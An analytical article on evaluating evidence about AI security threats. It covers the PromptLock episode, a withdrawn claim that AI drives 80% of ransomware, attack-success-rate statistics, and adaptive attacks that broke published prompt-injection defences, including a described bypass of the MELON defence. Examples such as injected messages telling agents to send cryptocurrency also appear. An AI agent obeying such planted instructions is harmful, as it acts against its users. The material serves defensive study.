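ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a public website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs. Security vendors search the uploads for new threats, and Cherepanov does so daily. He found the sample on 25 August, according to ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), and ESET announced it the next day. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that ESET's only information about the code's origin was that somebody in the United States had uploaded it.

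An upload to VirusTotal shows that somebody had a copy of a file, but not who wrote it or whether anyone has used it. The uploader could be a victim, a company's security team, a criminal checking whether antivirus software will catch a new program, or a researcher. The NYU team uploaded the PromptLock files while finishing its tests and hadn't clearly marked them as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

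From the start, ESET (2025) wrote that nobody had seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or a work in progress. This was a reasonable conclusion, because the function for destroying files didn't work yet and the prompts contained a Bitcoin address associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor. Any ransom sent there would not have reached the attacker. Cherepanov said in the interview that the current version "does not pose a serious threat".

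ESET was therefore right that this was not an active threat, but it still treated a university's experiment as a step towards crime. In its press release, ESET called the malware a potential "turning point in how cybercriminals operate". It wrote "the first AI-powered ransomware" in the headline, without the word "known". It left the proof-of-concept caveat to the last of five bullet points, and said in the same sentence that the threat "is very real".

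Some news reports repeated the caveat, including Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). Others claimed more than ESET had. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models", although no hackers had used PromptLock.

The press also made mistakes when it corrected the story. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said that ESET had claimed to have found the malware in the wild, and iTnews said that ESET had judged it to be functional ransomware made by malicious actors. ESET's blog post made neither claim. Anyone who read only these corrections would think ESET's mistake was worse than it was.

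Md Raz and colleagues at NYU write that they released "no usable ransomware samples", but they had uploaded the program to a site where paying customers can search the uploads. The statement can still be true if, as iTnews reports, the prototype didn't work outside the laboratory. Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the upload was "a stroke of luck" and that the coverage became widespread because the malware was presented as in the wild.

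### What ESET corrected and what it kept

ESET added a correction to the top of its blog post on 3 September, eight days after the announcement. ESET wrote that the NYU team had contacted it, that the team's prototype closely resembled the samples, and that this supported its view of PromptLock as a proof of concept. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of PromptLock's origin two days after the announcement. If both dates are right, ESET took six days to correct the post.

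The note also insisted that "our findings remain valid" and that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Whether that is true depends on what the words mean:

- If a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware, and "AI-powered" means that a model writes the code during the attack, the claim is plausible. Raz and colleagues make a similar claim for their own work.
- If "AI-powered" includes code that a model wrote beforehand, the claim is false. Raz and colleagues cite earlier research that used language models to produce working ransomware. The interview's title, with its "AI-written", has the same problem.
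- If ransomware has to be something that criminals have used to demand money, PromptLock doesn't count at all.

The OECD's incident monitor handled this distinction well. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes PromptLock as a hazard rather than an incident, because it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't caused any.

In December, ESET used PromptLock again, as the main example in its threat report for the second half of 2025. In the full report, ESET cites PromptLock as proof that its prediction of AI-made malware has come true, but credits NYU on the same page. It also describes better evidence, two programs called PromptSteal and QuietVault, which use language models while they run and which researchers have seen in real attacks. In both the press release and the web page introducing the report, ESET wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved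 from theory to reality" with the discovery of PromptLock, and didn't mention NYU. This was more than three months after the correction, and a journalist working from either page could easily have repeated the original mistake.

ESET could have made its broader point about criminals and AI without PromptLock. The day after ESET's announcement, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to break into networks, choose which data to steal and write extortion demands. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* (2025) and CyberScoop. Anthropic saw the activity on its own service, so it didn't have to guess from a file whether anyone had used the technique.

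### How the paper reached 80.83 per cent

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,811 ransomware events and attributes 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan and two at Safe Security.

The paper never defines "AI-enabled" or gives a test for whether a particular attack used AI. To get the percentage, Siegel and colleagues classified whole criminal groups rather than individual attacks, then counted all of each group's attacks. If a gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method could count all of its attacks for the year as AI-enabled.

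The 2,272 events belong to eight groups. The table shows the source that the paper cites beside each group's name.

| Group | Events in 2024 | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace post on how the vendor stopped an infection |
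| DragonForce | 84 | Halcyon page on an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point research on "AI-powered ransomware" |

(The paper's tables disagree about which of BlackBasta and ALPHV had 189 events and which had 155, but this doesn't affect the total.)

The four groups with CISA advisories account for 1,707 events, three-quarters of the supposedly AI-enabled total. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. The source for Akira is a forecast about the year after the attacks. Only the FunkSec source has a title claiming that a group was already using AI, and FunkSec's 74 events are 2.6 per cent of the 2,811. Siegel and colleagues also cite a Microsoft blog post and a list on GitHub for a longer table of 29 groups that use AI, but they don't explain what evidence either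 source contains on any of the eight.

The denominator is wrong too. Siegel and colleagues call 2,811 the total number of recorded ransomware events, but it exactly matches the 2024 total for ten groups in another of their tables. Those ten are the eight above plus Play, with 340 events, and Medusa, with 199, so every other ransomware group is missing. Even if the eight groups had used AI in every attack, the result would be a share of the ten groups' activity, not of all ransomware activity. Siegel and colleagues also label all ten groups "AI associated" in that table's heading, which would make the share 100 per cent.

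The same table shows that in 2023 the eight groups had 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 events, or 82.2 per cent. By the paper's own method, AI's share of ransomware therefore fell slightly in 2024. The fall is not evidence of any change in the use of AI, because the figure depends only on how active the eight groups were relative to the other two.

Siegel and colleagues also treat ordinary automation as AI in places. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks because both spread with little human help. They cite LockBit's ability to turn off antivirus software as an AI-powered tactic, although a simple script can do that.

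As the claim was repeated, it changed from a statement about who carried out the attacks to a stronger one about how they were carried out. In the body of the paper, the events "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". In the summary, AI "drives" 80 per cent of attacks. An MIT Sloan blog post was then titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which excerpts a report by The Register.

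### The objections and MIT's response

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who follows many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in late October. He objected that it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group uses AI, and that it included Emotet, which hadn't existed for years. He pointed out that the ransomware gang REvil was setting its ransom demands before generative AI became popular, and that CISA had never said REvil used AI to set them. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he "burst out laughing at the title" and laughed harder at the methodology, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025).

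Beaumont's objections are more useful because readers can check them against the paper's sources. He went further on LinkedIn, writing that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. His experience is extensive, but that doesn't show that there were none. Infosecurity Magazine noted that in August Anthropic had reported a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware.

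Critics also suspected a conflict of interest. Techzine reports that two MIT professors, whom it doesn't name, sit on the board of Safe Security and that the company funds the collaboration. The paper's title page identifies the two authors from Safe Security, but the paper doesn't mention board seats or funding. Gooding adds that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published it. She works for Socket, another security vendor, but readers can easily verify her point that the paper ends by urging companies to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and cites the company's own marketing. The paper therefore had a university's name on it but involved a vendor's usual incentive. That is a reason to examine the figure closely, but the figure fails because of how it was calculated, regardless of the funding.

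By 31 October, MIT had replaced the paper with a note saying that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". MIT Sloan also gave the blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel told reporters that he and his colleagues were working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the main points were that criminals' use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point is reasonable, but it implies that the paper lacked the measurement its title depended on. No revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

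### Why the statistic lasted longer

ESET corrected its mistake in eight days because the NYU team recognised the program as its own and ESET could compare the team's prototype with its samples. ESET had also described the code in detail and published digital fingerprints of seven files, so other researchers could identify them. Most of its technical account remained correct once the author was known.

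The 80 per cent figure had been available for more than six months when MIT withdrew it. Nobody has a complete record of which ransomware attacks used AI, so critics couldn't give MIT the right number and could only show that the evidence for the existing one was missing. The paper included the group totals and the sources, so readers could check them without inside knowledge, but few of the people who repeated the figure seem to have looked. Rosenquist (2025) linked to the paper in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*. SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI* concluded that AI was "today's norm in ransomware attacks".

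The corrections also differed in quality. In its note, ESET identified the real source of the samples and explained which conclusions it was keeping. MIT didn't say what was wrong, so people who had quoted the 80 per cent figure couldn't tell whether to change it, qualify it or drop it. The vendor Darktrace handled a wrong statistic much better in August 2025. The note at the top of Foulger (2025), in *2025 Cyber Threat Landscape*, states that an earlier version gave the number of QR codes in phishing emails in one month as over 1 million, when it was over 100,000, so readers know exactly what to replace.

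### Counting attacks instead of gangs

A proper estimate would need a definition of AI use, because a polished phishing email and an agent that breaks into a network by itself are very different. It would also need a sample of attacks from all kinds of gangs, and evidence about each attack. For many attacks that evidence won't exist. A well-written email, for example, doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, and ESET acknowledges in its December report that it is difficult to tell which attacks should count as AI-powered.

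Suppose investigators examine 500 attacks and find clear signs of AI in 20, good evidence against it in 180, and nothing conclusive in the other 300. The true share of attacks that used AI could be anywhere from 4 to 64 per cent. That range is wide, but it accurately reflects the evidence, and better logs would narrow it.

Surveys don't solve the problem. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports what victims believe, but victims rarely see how the attackers worked. Gooding quotes the threat analyst Harlan Carvey making the same objection to an earlier survey of security chiefs, which measured their fears.

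Investigations of individual attacks are slower but more informative. In November 2026, *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the vendor Bitdefender, described a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Bitdefender had not investigated such a case before. Martin Zugec, who contributed to the report, had complained during the MIT controversy about the industry's obsession with "fictional threats", so the team was not inclined to overstate AI's role. Siegel and colleagues had written that AI was already automating "entire attack sequences". If that had been true of most ransomware in 2024, Bitdefender would probably have come across an example sooner.

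AI had clearly become more important to attackers by 2026. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference found AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the usual methods. New percentages have also appeared, as in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026). "Linked to" could refer to attacks in which investigators found AI at work, or to every attack by a gang that has ever used it. Before comparing 84 per cent with 80, a reader would need to know which meaning applies and whether the new figure's total includes all gangs.

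## How vendor reports compare with academic red-teaming and vulnerability disclosure

A security vendor's report usually gives the fullest account of how an attack works. Academic studies give better evidence of how often such attacks succeed, and a CVE entry is better evidence that a particular product has the flaw. The table compares the three, using the cases described so far.

| | Vendor's report | Academic red-teaming | Maker's advisory and CVE entry |
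|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Often claims it, though EchoLeak and agentjacking both reused known methods | Reviewers ask about earlier work, but a case study still called EchoLeak the first of its kind | No assessment |
| Severity | Tends towards the worst case, as with LayerX's own score of 10.0 | Measures success at a set goal, rarely the cost to a customer | A label or score that others may dispute, as with SearchLeak |
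| Repeatability | Often gives the steps but not the number of tries, as with EchoLeak and SearchLeak | Usually counts failures and often shares code | Gives no steps to repeat |
| Speed | Varies: six days after telling Sentry, 15 days after contacting Perplexity, about five months for EchoLeak | Months for peer review, though many authors post a draft first | Same day as the vendor's report for EchoLeak, 11 days earlier for SearchLeak, about three months later for LiteLLM |
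| Conflicts of interest | The vendor may sell protection against the attack | Authors need publications, and some work for makers or vendors | The maker often judges its own product |

### One success in how many tries?

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves a defined goal. A video of one successful attack shows only that this rate is greater than zero. Most AI assistants generate text partly at random, so the same malicious email can work once and fail the next time. A viewer can't tell how many times the vendor tried the attack before it worked.

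A low rate can still be enough for an attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds 2 per cent of the time is not reliable, but a vendor could fairly call it dangerous because an attacker can repeat it. The probability that 100 tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. That chance passes 50 per cent at the 35th try, and sending 35 emails costs almost nothing.

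The calculation doesn't work if the attempts depend on each other. Imagine an attack that always works at the 2 per cent of companies with a certain setting and never works anywhere else. An attacker who sends 100 emails to one company has only a 2 per cent chance of success, but one who emails 100 different companies has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. The average rate is 2 per cent in both cases, so it helps to know whether the successes were spread across companies or concentrated in a few.

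Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a bigger collection of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. He reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

Few vendors publish enough figures for any of these calculations. Zscaler, for instance, doesn't give the number of tries in its payment test. Tenet Security did report a success rate for ghostjacking, which worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. But if Tenet made exactly ten attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 60 to 98 per cent. Similarly, a maker that tries an attack 100 times without success can't safely conclude that it never works, because an attack with a true success rate of 3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row.

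### Why success rates from different studies may not match

In August 2026 Cohen and Segal (2026) reported for the security vendor Alice that all eight leading models they tested had failed most of 147 adversarial scenarios set in companies. In Gray Swan's contest, attackers succeeded in only 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Both results could be right, because Gray Swan's figure is a share of attempts and Alice's is a share of scenarios. An attacker who rarely succeeds can still beat most scenarios if allowed enough tries. With a 3 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 23 independent tries. The goals differed too, because Gray Swan's contestants also had to hide the attack from the user.

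Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when two success rates can be compared. They found that researchers make invalid comparisons between jailbreaks. They liken these to judging a new drug by comparing the share of its patients alive after two years with the share of other patients alive after three.

One study they re-examined had compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The study's own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests. The rival method, which adds a specially computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31 per cent. However, the study generated 392 answers per request with its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while it generated only one answer per request with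 the rival method. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 per cent on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who reports a new jailbreak should show that it works better than making the plain request 50 times.

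The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and is often another language model. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be:

Measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. On the first model's answers, the judge counts 76 per cent of the successes and 16 per cent of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the second model's answers, it counts 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The second model looks less safe, although the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both.

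The goals can be faulty as well. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A model that answers an allowed request gets a worse safety score even though it has behaved properly.

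All six authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people measure the safety of AI products, but readers can check the arithmetic. Their examples are jailbreaks. The problem with judges is smaller for data theft, because a researcher can check whether the data reached the attacker's server. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, uses fixed checks of this kind.

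An attack can suit one model better than another, which makes comparisons unfair even if every result is judged correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker planted injections in recordings of 85 agent tasks, then replayed the recordings on the model under test. The report advises caution in comparing models because the attacker had trained against Anthropic's Claude models and because replaying one model's task on another can produce odd behaviour.

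Changing one condition at a time can reduce such problems. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) used this approach in an October study of 14 models, with an adaptive attacker. If the tools, the task and the number of tries stay the same and only the model changes, a difference in success rates probably comes from the model. The result still applies only to the versions tested, because a maker can replace the model inside a product, or add a filter, without changing the product's name.

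### Defences that had passed their own tests

The choice of attacks matters even more when researchers test a defence. Many use a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier systems, but a real attacker who meets a defence will try something else. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Sander Schulhoff, who draws on this study in his criticism of guardrails.

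The researchers used four kinds of attack. One used the model's internal calculations to find effective text. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. A third had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled too. The table shows some of the results for prompt injection.

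| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
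| PIGuard | Also a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

By contrast, attacks from a standard list succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2 per cent.

The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of an injection. The attack got around this with a note telling automated systems to ignore the malicious instructions if they were only summarising the file. The agent then followed the malicious instructions in the first run but not in the second, so MELON did not detect the injection.

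These figures don't mean that nine out of ten criminal emails would get through. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors could see the detector's confidence scores, which an outsider attacking Copilot could not. They wanted to find out whether a defence would break, and treated the effort required as a separate question. They warn against ranking the 12 defences by these rates, because the tests differed. They also think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

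Their comparison of human and automated attacks needs similar care. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the human contestants in 100 per cent. But the contestants were credited with a case if anyone in a large group broke it, which is an easier standard than a single program has to meet.

The broader finding is better supported. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had already broken eight defences for agents with attacks designed for each. From the US government's early experiments on hijacking agents, NIST also concluded that such tests need to be adaptive. Google DeepMind's researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of Model Armor, a Google product. However, none of the 12 defences tracks where data came from and limits the agent's actions accordingly, as Microsoft's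 FIDES does, so the study provides little evidence about defences of that kind.

Most published success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks, according to *AutoPI* (2026), a November paper on automated red-teaming. *AutoPI* reports its own rates for different numbers of attempts, so readers can see how much repeated attempts raise the rate. A vendor that claims its guardrail stops 99 per cent of attacks should likewise say who chose the attacks and whether those people had seen the guardrail first.

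### The faults of academic work

Academic publishing also favours attacks. In Zhang's count, attack papers outnumbered defence papers at all four main security conferences, by between 1.95 and 3.5 to one, though defences were slightly ahead at several leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. The count isn't comprehensive, because some of the overviews behind it cover a single kind of attack. Zhang also classed methods for evading facial recognition as attacks, though people may use them to protect their privacy.

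Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026), in *Who Shares What?*, seem to have found the opposite. They classified 9,728 conference talks and papers from 2014 to 2022 and found more on defence than on attack at every conference except DEF CON. A language model did the classifying from abstracts, and its labels matched those of human readers on 92.4 per cent of a sample of 264. The study covered all of computer security, whereas Zhang covered only AI, so both could be right. Walter and colleagues also found no evidence that sponsorship significantly affected who spoke at industry conferences. This is a point in the vendors' favour, although the reports they publish on their own websites don't go through a conference's selection process.

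Zhang's complaint about favourable test conditions is stronger. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from a model's training updates. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single example, but companies rarely train models that way. A vendor's demonstration has a similar weakness when it relies on a convenient extension already being installed.

Academic tests also often leave out the product around the model. A test of Copilot's model alone could overstate the danger, because it wouldn't include Microsoft's filters, but it would also miss SearchLeak's race condition.

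*LivePI* (2026) tests an agent in conditions close to real use. It plants instructions in emails, group chats, files, web pages and code repositories, then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal. One test uses a WhatsApp group message instructing the agent to send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. The results may not apply to a company's own product, which may have different permissions and filters.

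Some vendors have adopted academic methods. In its test of an email summariser, Forcepoint set its criteria for success in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a flattering definition after seeing the results. But it weakened the report by predicting similar results from other models after testing only Claude Haiku 4.5. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) combines the strengths of vendor and academic research. The company found scripts on its own service containing instructions meant to mislead its AI detection systems, then measured how such instructions affected several models. University researchers would have had trouble finding the scripts, and Cloudflare needed the measurements to know whether the instructions worked.

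Vendors that publish measurements still have a commercial motive. PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having "leading" attack success rates on models from every provider. A high rate is good publicity for a firm that sells protection, so the firm has little reason to look for a setting in which the models do well. A developer publishing tests of its own model has the opposite incentive.

### What a CVE entry establishes

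A CVE entry is good evidence that a named product has or had a flaw, but its value depends on who issued it. Several hundred organisations are authorised to assign CVE numbers, each within its own area. They include software makers such as Microsoft, national agencies, companies that run bug bounty programmes and some security vendors. MITRE can assign numbers for products that no other organisation covers.

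The best confirmation of a vendor's finding is a CVE entry issued by the maker of the affected product, as with EchoLeak. The maker can inspect its own code and has little reason to invent a flaw in it. An entry issued by anyone else shows that the issuer found the evidence reasonable. The maker may still disagree, and the CVE catalogue has a "disputed" tag for such cases.

The number of CVE entries is a poor guide to the number of separate problems. OX Security listed ten that all concern the same mistake in different products. The weakness that makes prompt injection possible has no CVE number, because the catalogue lists flaws in particular products, not general limitations of a technology.

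The CVE catalogue suits hosted services poorly because administrators use it mainly to find software they need to update. For years, makers often published nothing about flaws they had fixed on their own servers. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, which is why customers can look up EchoLeak and SearchLeak. A less serious flaw in Copilot may never get an entry, so the public record probably makes Copilot's flaws look rarer and more severe than they are. For the same reason, a missing entry is only weak evidence against a vendor's report on a hosted AI product. An entry may also be missing because the maker doesn't accept that the behaviour is a flaw, as in the LayerX case.

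### Flaws that earn no reward

Many AI companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, but their programmes generally exclude jailbreaks. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it said that problems with what a model writes aren't separate bugs it can fix directly. Google's rules for AI flaws, announced in October 2025, also exclude jailbreaks and other content problems, which Google asks people to report inside the product. Google does pay for attacks that make an assistant leak private data or take a harmful action. Some companies make exceptions for serious jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets past its safeguards on many dangerous questions.

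These rules make practical sense, because people could keep submitting bad answers indefinitely to a programme that paid for every one. But when a maker rejects a jailbreak as out of scope, that doesn't mean the jailbreak fails. A payment is more informative, since a maker has little reason to pay for a flaw it can't confirm. Perplexity's $6,000 reward to Hacktron is better evidence of a flaw in Comet than a press release would be.

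Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a broader system for reporting flaws, including harmful behaviour that isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. They propose a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. They also want AI companies to accept a wide range of reports and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

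The proposal's standard form, which records the system's version and the steps to reproduce a flaw, would have made the Comet dispute much easier to settle. Its shared channel could have prevented the argument over a Google document that Perplexity couldn't open, and its coordination centre would suit OX Security's findings, which concerned many products at once. The proposal would not have settled the argument between OX Security and Anthropic over who should fix the problem. It also depends on makers agreeing to take part, and they have less reason to agree if they have more to hide.

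### Evidence from denial-of-service reports

Vendors' reports can be compared more directly with independent measurements in an older field, the study of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 reports on these attacks by 22 vendors, most of them about 2022. It then compared ten data sets from vendors, a European internet exchange and academic sensors, covering 2019 to 2023.

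Even the most detailed reports didn't clearly explain how the vendor had identified attacks. None compared attack counts with overall traffic, so readers couldn't tell whether attacks were growing faster than the vendor's user base. Some vendors picked numbers that made the growth look alarming. A rise of 500 per cent, for instance, can be a small change in absolute terms. Hiesgen and colleagues suggest that marketing concerns may lead companies to revise what their technical staff write.

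Some vendors, however, reported declines. F5 reported 9.7 per cent fewer attacks, and Arelion described a "dramatic" reduction. The reports and the data largely agreed on direct attacks, in which the attacker's machines send traffic straight to the victim. Five reports described an increase and none described a decrease, while four of the five data sources showed an upward trend.

The sources agreed much less about attacks that use other people's servers. In these attacks, the attacker sends the servers small requests that appear to come from the victim, and the servers send the victim much larger replies. Two reports described an increase in such attacks and three a decrease. In the data, no two sources rose and fell together for the whole period. Even two academic networks of decoy servers, which measured the same kind of attack in similar ways, showed opposite trends in 2023. A vendor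 whose figure differs from an academic one isn't necessarily wrong, since the vendor and the academics may be observing different parts of the internet.

Staff of Netscout and Akamai, two of the vendors that supplied data, co-wrote the study, so it isn't wholly independent of the industry. But the academics couldn't have seen those companies' figures without these co-authors.

The comparison applies best to reports on trends, such as Unit 42's percentages for hidden instructions on web pages. These also rest on private customer data, with no agreed definition of an attack and no total to compare the cases with. The problem may be worse for prompt injection, because independent scans for hidden instructions are recent and can't cover private email, while researchers have run sensors for denial-of-service attacks for years. The comparison is much less useful for a report on a single flaw, such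 as EchoLeak, because the product's maker can test the flaw directly.

Hiesgen and colleagues also found a way to check private data without publishing it. They gave vendors a list of targets that the academic sensors had detected under attack, and the vendors reported which ones appeared in their own records. Researchers who scan the web for prompt injections could similarly give vendors a list of malicious pages and ask how many their customers' AI agents had visited.
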